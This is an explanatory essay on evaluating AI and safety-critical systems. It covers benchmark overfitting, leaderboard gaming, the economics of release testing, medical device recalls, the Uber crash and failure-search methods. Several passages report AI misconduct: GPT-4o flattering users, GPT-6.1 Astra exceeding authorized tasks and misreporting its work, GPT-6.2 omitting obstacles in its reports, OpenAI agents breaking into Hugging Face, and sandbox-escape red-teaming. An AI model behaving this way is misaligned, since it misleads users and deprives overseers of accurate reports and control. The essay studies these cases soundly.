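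Large test sets explain part of the Kaggle result. The busiest of the four competitions had about 35,000 submissions, but its public test set had 249,344 examples, so chance moved each score by only about 0.1 points. Even if all the submissions had been independent and equally good, the luckiest would have scored about 0.4 points too high. The teams were also trying to build good models rather than work out the test answers.

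*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout for cases where reuse might do more harm. Developers send each model to a program called Thresholdout, which alone has access to the held-out data. If the model does about as well on those data as on the training set, the program only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Developers can check an enormous number of models this way, as long as few of the models overfit.

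Dwork and colleagues also give a counting argument that shows why short replies are safer. After k yes-or-no replies, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, so a developer with a fixed procedure can arrive at no more than 2ᵏ different models. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over all of them gives

Pr(|R̂(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2ᵏ × 2 exp(−2nt²)

With 10,000 test examples and 100 replies, the 95% margin grows from 1.4 points to about 6. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the Kaggle results suggest that the usual error is much smaller. Like the original bound, the guarantee doesn't cover distribution shift.

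### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Companies have more to gain from a high rank than most Kaggle teams do, and they can sometimes choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties.

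Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could test several unreleased models on the Arena and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision, bringing its total to 43. The lead author and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which also competes on the Arena.

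The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. They simulated the effect instead, but the paper gives inconsistent results. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

They also ran a small experiment with Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the difference. A company that published only the higher score would still have moved up four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

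LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also says that any company may test private variants and that it published its policy in March 2024. LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in if the company tested more than ten models in parallel.

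In an earlier reply, the Arena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this doesn't address cherry-picking, because a company can decide which model to release after seeing the scores.

New votes correct for luck, so LMArena is probably right that this part of the gain is temporary. But new votes don't remove a variant's real advantage in pleasing Arena voters. LMArena regards helping companies find their best models as a benefit, and it is one for people whose tastes and questions resemble those of Arena voters, but it may not help someone who needs a model for medical records.

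Singh and colleagues found some evidence that developers can tune a model to Arena prompts. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

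### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

A benchmark can also stop being useful because its items are faulty or because models have already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a software bug and the code from before it was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

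OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and 5.1% had other problems.

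OpenAI also looked for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test items or their answers during training. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For certain tasks, each could reproduce parts of the original repair or details of the task description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve without inside knowledge.

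The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had struggled with them. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The selection also made the audit better at finding tests that reject good repairs than tests that accept bad ones. The contamination check produced examples of contamination but no estimate of how much it had raised scores. Epoch AI, a separate research organization that does its own runs of the benchmark, also labels it "Flawed".

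OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

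Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and some had descriptions that omitted or misstated what the tests required. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but only the flagged ones received a close review, so the other 445 may include faults that the filter missed. Models can also pass some broken tasks. The top-scoring model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, and by the engineers' count, at least 14% of the benchmark must be tasks that it passed and they considered broken.

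### What developers gain from ranking

On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Luck can't explain much of that, because with 731 tasks the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about six points above its true pass rate by chance. Contamination and weak tests may have contributed, although OpenAI's February audit found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the rise was probably a real improvement in passing tests of this kind. Automatic scoring let developers measure that improvement across many versions without paying people to read the code.

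As models approach the top of a benchmark, developers learn less from each further gain. The median rise in the record on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. A new model could gain those four by solving every task the old one solved plus four more, or by solving 24 new ones and failing 20 that the old one had solved. The score is the same in both cases, but a company that already relied on the old model would care a great deal about those 20.

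Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that people make when they treat accuracy as a measure of fitness for use. One is that the input no longer matters once the model has answered. A developer who keeps only the number of right and wrong answers can't tell whether a car's camera system missed a pedestrian on the pavement or one crossing the road. Another is that all failures are equally bad. Developers often already have the data to examine failures separately, but doing so takes time and doesn't raise a model's rank.

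## Evaluating in order to be confident enough to release

After picking the best of several models, a developer must still decide whether to release it. If the model's test results look good, more testing will cost money, delay the release and perhaps find nothing. The developer may therefore stop testing while a serious failure remains undetected. Stopping can be in the developer's interest even when more testing would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

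### When another search is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that one more round of testing would find a serious failure, which the developer would then fix. If the failure reached users, it would cost the developer L_D and everyone else L_O. The search costs C, including the cost of delay. A developer that counts only its own losses will search if

p × L_D > C

For society as a whole, the search is worthwhile if

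p × (L_D + L_O) > C

Suppose, using invented figures, that a search costs the developer $2 million and has a 2% chance of preventing a failure that would cost the developer $10 million and other people $190 million. On average, the search saves the developer $0.2 million (2% of $10 million), so the developer loses $1.8 million by searching. It saves society as a whole, including the developer, $4 million (2% of $200 million), which is twice what the search costs.

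With these losses, the developer would search only if the chance of finding a serious failure were above 20%, but society would gain from a search if the chance were above 1%. At a 2% chance, the developer would gain from searching only if it bore at least $100 million of the loss. Its actual share depends on whether injured people can trace the harm to the model and win compensation, and on how many customers leave.

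Good test results make a developer less inclined to search because they lower p. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious failure, and the standard tests would catch it 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the failure is there falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

But if the standard tests could never have caught the failure because they measure something else, the chance is still 10% after a clean result. A search that was sure to find it would then be worth $20 million to society, while a developer who trusted the tests would value it at about $4.3 million. In September 2026, six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's tests and risks, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

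### The cost of knowing

Finding a failure can leave a developer worse off than never having looked. The developer may have to fix it, postpone the release or tell customers and regulators, and a written record could later help someone prove in court that the developer knew about it. If nobody looks, the developer may never face these consequences, especially if the harm is rare or hard to trace.

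Let F be the cost to the developer of dealing with a failure once it is known. The search now pays for the developer only if

p × (L_D − F) > C

If F is $15 million in the same illustration, each discovery saves the developer $10 million and costs it $15 million, so the developer would decline the search even if it were free. For society, the search still saves 2% of $185 million, or $3.7 million, at a cost of $2 million.

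The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analysed a similar problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their theoretical model, a company that must disclose what it learns has less reason to investigate its product's risks than one that may keep bad news to itself. The difference disappears under strict liability, where the company pays for any harm its product causes, even if it was careful.

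The claim that AI developers avoid tests for this reason is an inference from their incentives. Such avoidance would be hard to document, because a test that nobody ran leaves no results, and a developer may skip a test simply because nobody thought of it.

### Testing to find errors

People may also test too gently without any financial reason. In *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), the computer scientist Glenford Myers defined testing as running a program with the intention of finding errors, so a test succeeds when it finds one. He rejected the common idea that the purpose of testing is to show that a program works, arguing that people with that goal tend to pick inputs that are unlikely to make it fail.

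Myers began his book by asking readers to write tests for a program that takes three whole numbers as the sides of a triangle and reports whether all three sides, only two, or none are equal. Most people think of testing it on a valid triangle of each kind. Fewer try 1, 2 and 3, which can't form a triangle, or a side of zero, or a negative number. Myers listed 14 points that a good set of tests should cover and reported that experienced professional programmers covered 7.8 of them on average.

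*A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing* (Salman, Turhan and Vegas, 2019) looked for the same habit in 42 graduate students. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The students designed tests for a program from a written specification, some of them under time pressure. The researchers classed a test as confirmatory if it checked behaviour the specification described, and as disconfirmatory if it went beyond the specification. The students designed significantly more confirmatory tests than disconfirmatory ones. Time pressure made no detectable difference, so giving testers more time may not be enough to change the habit.

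The participants were students, and the study mainly measured what kind of tests they designed, not how many errors they would miss. A specification also leads people to test what it describes, and these tests can find errors too, since programs often fail to do what they are supposed to do. The habit is most harmful when it leaves a whole kind of failure untested. For example, a model's score on maths problems reflects its wrong answers, but it can't show that the model flatters people who ask for personal advice.

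### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

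OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

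Before the release, OpenAI had checked the combined model in several ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of data | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
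| Hands-on sessions with internal experts | Whether the model was helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mainly covered deliberate misuse. Its release process included no sycophancy evaluation, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems.

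OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update just because testers were uneasy. It released the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poor evidence of whether the update had made the model more helpful or more flattering, because users tend to like both changes. If each kind of update would win such a test 80% of the time, a win does not change the odds between them. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have helped OpenAI distinguish the two.

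OpenAI spent the weekend watching the model in use, and by Sunday 27 April staff could see that it was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI afterwards promised to

- treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good
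- add evaluations of sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some models before release
- explain the known limitations of smaller updates as well as major ones.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, described OpenAI's original checks as fairly extensive, with on the order of hundreds of signals. It also noted that odd models are common during development and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. In its account, OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they rarely objected, their unease about this update deserved far more weight than it got, but if they objected to most updates, following their advice would have blocked many good ones.

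The only motive for the release that OpenAI's account documents is the good response from users, and misplaced trust in the tests is enough to explain the decision. Critics may suspect that OpenAI was also hurrying to keep up with rivals or wanted people to spend more time on ChatGPT. Its A/B tests did measure patterns of use, but OpenAI does not cite either motive.

OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, so releasing it too early was less risky for the company. Some problems of tone may also only become clear when many people use a model. But a rollback can't undo what someone has already done on a model's advice. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

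### Recalls of AI medical devices

If companies often stop testing too early, products that had less testing should fail more often after release. Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Nearly all came through the 510(k) pathway, which does not require prospective testing on people.

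By November 2024, 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been involved in 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Adjusted for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

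A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found a similar gap in its raw figures.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The odds of a recall were therefore about 3.2 times as high for devices without a study as for those with one. But the gap shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study (95% credible interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). The two intervals largely overlap.

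Hardware may explain part of the change. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but 2.1% of software-only devices. If the combined devices were also less likely to have a clinical study, some of the raw gap comes from their equipment. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference.

On the other hand, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. They held constant whether a device already appeared in databases of safety problems. If a lack of testing leads to safety problems that then lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. They also had only 43 recalled devices, too few to determine how large the effect is.

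Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch faster, but say this needs further study. They had no direct evidence about why any company skipped a clinical test. A recall also happens only after someone finds a failure and acts on it, and large companies may have sold more units, giving more people the chance to notice a fault, or monitored their products more closely.

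The counts are also in some doubt. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers in Lee and colleagues' study. The two studies used different cut-off dates, which may partly explain why their counts of recalled devices differ (60 and 43).

A hospital could reasonably treat missing clinical evidence as a warning sign, because it is associated with recalls in both sets of raw figures. That association doesn't establish how many recalls a clinical study would have prevented. Reported studies also aren't always demanding. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that most such studies were retrospective and only 2% involved randomized trials.

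### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies also have selfish reasons to find failures, because a dangerous product can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. If lawsuits and lost customers raised the developer's loss in the first illustration from $10 million to $110 million, the search would save the developer $2.2 million on average, more than its $2 million cost.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and misreported what it had done more often than the previous model did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.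 The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the reports did not identify.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. A developer that judged the model only by completed tasks could have seen an improvement. OpenAI announced the pause the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful to it.

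As Jain explained, the reason for the decision was that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standard. Other evidence suggests why that standard had become stricter. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company has strengthened its alignment requirements since the break-in. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases but says they give the company "greater confidence to safely move forward". It is plausible that OpenAI also feared for its reputation or expected tougher regulation, but this is an inference.

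Some of the new testing fits Myers's definition. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape the closed systems it trains them in, reach the internet and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If a team escapes, OpenAI has a flaw to repair before the next training run.

GPT-6.1 Astra is one of at least two models that developers have held back. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that Anthropic cancelled the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding flaws in software, then released a more restricted version in June. These cases show that developers sometimes hold back a model that is ready to sell. They don't show how often developers stop looking for failures too soon, because a developer won't cancel a release over a failure it hasn't found.

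Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not make that decision. A company that sets its own standard can also change it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its system card as reporting that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, since GPT-6.2 may still have been more honest than GPT-6.1.

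### When to stop looking

Even a developer that bore every loss itself would have to stop testing at some point. People can ask a language model almost anything, so nobody can list every way it might fail.

Suppose a model has a 4% chance of containing a failure that would cost $200 million. Each round of testing costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of finding the failure if it is there. Each round that finds nothing makes the next one less valuable.

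| Round | Chance of failure beforehand | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | $4.0 million | $2 million |
| 2 | 2.0% | $2.04 million | $2 million |
| 3 | 1.0% | $1.03 million | $2 million |

Society gains from the first round and roughly breaks even on the second. The third costs more than it saves, so the developer should skip it and release the model with about a 1% chance that the failure is still there. A developer that would bear only $10 million of the loss would not pay for even the first round.

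The table's figures hold only if each round tests something new, since repeating the same tests would miss the same failures. They also depend on the starting chance of 4%, which a real developer would have to estimate.

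## How to search for failure modes and estimate what is still missing

A failure mode is a way in which a system goes wrong, together with the conditions that cause it. For example, "the car misses people in dark clothes on unlit roads" is specific enough for an engineer to know what to repair and for a driver to know when to take over, while "the car sometimes misses pedestrians" is too vague for either purpose. Developers can search for failure modes methodically, and if they record what happens in real use, they can also estimate how much their list leaves out.

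### From the intended use to a list of failures

Suppose a car maker is developing an emergency braking program. The company first writes down the intended use, for example that the program will stop the car for people and vehicles on city streets, day and night, at up to 60 km/h. The developers have to test all of these conditions and prevent or warn against use outside them.

The developers then work out what could go wrong. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) treats hazards as departures from the intended behaviour. The car might fail to brake when it should, brake too little, brake too hard or speed up. They pair each departure with driving situations, because the harm it can do depends on the situation. Braking too hard matters little on an empty street but can cause a crash if a lorry is close behind.

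Each dangerous pair of conditions needs a test, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions with two values each, such as day or night and wet or dry, give 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination with 50 labelled examples would take 51,200 examples. For conditions that developers can name in advance, Piratla proposes labelling only a limited number of examples and using a statistical model to estimate accuracy for every combination.

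These tests cover only the failures somebody foresaw, so the developers also need to look for others. They can invite outsiders to break the program, generate unusual inputs automatically and read reports from test drivers. When they find a failure, they record the input, the conditions, how often the failure recurs when they repeat the test and how much harm it could do. After fixing it, they rerun all the tests and resume the search, because retraining can bring back an old failure or introduce a new one.

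### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have ranked failures for decades using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product could fail and scores each one from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how likely existing checks are to miss the failure, so a 10 means they would almost certainly miss it. In the traditional version, the team multiplies each failure's three scores and deals with the failure with the highest result first. Here is a small example for the braking program, with invented scores.

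| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard for a shadow on the road | 6 | 6 | 5 | 180 |
| Doesn't brake for a person crossing an unlit road | 10 | 3 | 5 | 150 |
| Brakes late when the camera is dirty | 8 | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| Sounds a warning for no reason | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 |

The well-known objection to multiplying the scores is that they are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a 6, but not necessarily 1.7 times as bad. Suppose the program misses a pedestrian once in 10 million kilometres, at an average cost of $5 million, and brakes for a shadow once in 100,000 kilometres, at an average cost of $10,000. Over 10 million kilometres, the missed pedestrian costs $5 million and braking for 100 shadows costs $1 million. Both failures have the same detection score, so the missed pedestrian should come first, even though the product of its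 scores is lower.

Multiplication also gives a one-point change more weight at the bottom of a scale. Raising an occurrence score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 11%. A team can avoid these problems by dealing with the most severe failures first and using the other scores only to order failures of similar severity. If it has real estimates of cost and frequency, it can multiply those instead.

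The table is useful even if the team never multiplies the scores, because filling in the detection column requires the team to consider whether its tests could catch each failure at all. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no release test measured it. If OpenAI had drawn up such a table, sycophancy would have deserved a high detection score.

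### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers that come from gaps in the specification, where nobody specified what the system should do, and from weaknesses in performance, where the system can't do it well enough. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a gap or weakness may lead to dangerous behaviour only in specific circumstances, which engineers call triggering conditions. Low sun shining into a camera could be one.

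Developers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | No change needed | Evaluate each one and reduce its risk |
| Unknown | No change needed | Search for them and show that the remaining risk is low |

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a machine-learning program that brakes for pedestrians, developers add any hazardous scenario they discover during validation to the known ones. They can then change the system, restrict its use or have it hand control to the driver.

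A shorter list of hazardous scenarios doesn't necessarily mean a safer car. The standard's groups count scenarios regardless of risk, so developers could eliminate a hundred trivial hazards and leave a deadly one. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) also points out that the standard gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur, and instead suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk. By the rule of three, developers who rely on test driving for this need hundreds of millions of miles to rule out even a modest rate of fatal crashes.

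### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

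| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, soon predicting that it would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
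| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognized an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

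The software was one cause of the crash, but the NTSB named the human operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but she was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

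Uber could have discovered the danger without a sophisticated search. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they had met people crossing outside crosswalks while the software was driving. Uber trained operators for such encounters on a closed course with motorized dummies, but it did not design its software to handle them. Under ISO 21448, which ISO published four years after the crash, this would count as a gap in the specification of a known hazard. Uber also had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

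Working out hazards from the intended use would have served Uber better than relying on its crash record. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in none did the Uber car hit a pedestrian. But anyone who wrote down "city streets at night" as the intended use and asked where people might walk would have thought of people in the middle of the road.

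After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for people crossing anywhere, keep track of an object's past positions when its classification changed, and brake hard without waiting. The company also stopped disabling Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. In Volvo's simulations, this system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Both companies were testing their own products on a crash they already knew about, so the results don't show how the new software would handle a different, unforeseen hazard. When Uber resumed public testing in December 2018, it also limited the cars to a one-mile loop and a top speed of 25 mph.

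### CheckList

Language has no equivalent of a street map, so developers of language systems need another way to decide what to test. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposes CheckList, a table with a row for each capability a system needs and a column for each type of test. The paper suggests ten capabilities to start with, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events, recognizing names, coping with typing errors and fairness. Users are supposed to add others that matter for their task.

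CheckList has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a program that judges sentiment should not call negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way or leave it alone. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make it more positive.

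The second and third types compare a model's answers before and after a change to the input, so testers can run them on real, unlabelled text. For the first type, testers can write templates. For example, "I didn't love the food" becomes a template with gaps for the negation, the verb and the noun, and a program fills the gaps with every combination from lists of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on three commercial sentiment services in November 2019. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews. The table gives the share of cases that each system failed.

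| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" should not be negative | 19% | 54% | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% | 7% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" should be positive | 41% | 37% | 42% | 19% | 11% |
| Changing a place name should not change the answer | 7% | 21% | 15% | 8% | 6% |
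| Swapping two neighbouring letters should not change the answer | 6% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Adding an insult should not make the answer more positive | 1% | 35% | 5% | 0% | 13% |

The table exaggerates how badly the systems did overall, because its tests were selected for high failure rates. Current language models would probably pass most of them. But BERT's results show how a held-out score can hide a failure even when developers check the relevant subset of the data. About 18% of the held-out film reviews contained a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. It still failed 85% of the test sentences that ended with "but it wasn't" or something similar. The change of subject from films to airlines can't easily explain this, since BERT made no mistakes on simple airline sentences such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary".

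Ribeiro and colleagues then invited the team behind Microsoft's service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested its product against public benchmarks and its own collections of difficult cases, and had spent years fixing problems that customers reported. It thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. Some covered things the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and sentences like "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about, though the paper does not give a count. Because several of the paper's authors helped run the session and one worked at Microsoft, the session is weaker evidence than a controlled trial would be.

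They ran a small trial with 18 people who had experience in language processing. Each spent two hours testing a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six received no special help, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the tool for making templates.

| Average per person | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
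| Examples per test | 7 | 5 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit came from a short written list of things to think about. The templates produced about 40 times as many examples per test but helped each person find less than one additional bug on average, a difference that could easily be chance with groups of six. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a person who had written no tests gave nearly the same ratings overall.

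### Searching automatically

People can think of only so many tests, and some failures depend on details that nobody would guess. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) built a program that learns where to look for failures. They studied two simulated agents, programs that choose actions to achieve a goal. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over.

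A well-trained agent fails too rarely for another program to learn what causes its failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a network on these records to estimate the chance of failure from given starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. They then drew many random sets of starting conditions, ran the agent only on the set with the highest estimate, and repeated this until the agent failed.

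They tried this on five agents of each kind. For the typical driving agent, the search took an average of five runs to find a crash, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. For the typical humanoid, it took 33 runs instead of 110,000. Random testing of that humanoid would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more runs than it took to train the agent. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the search was still about 61 times as fast as random testing.

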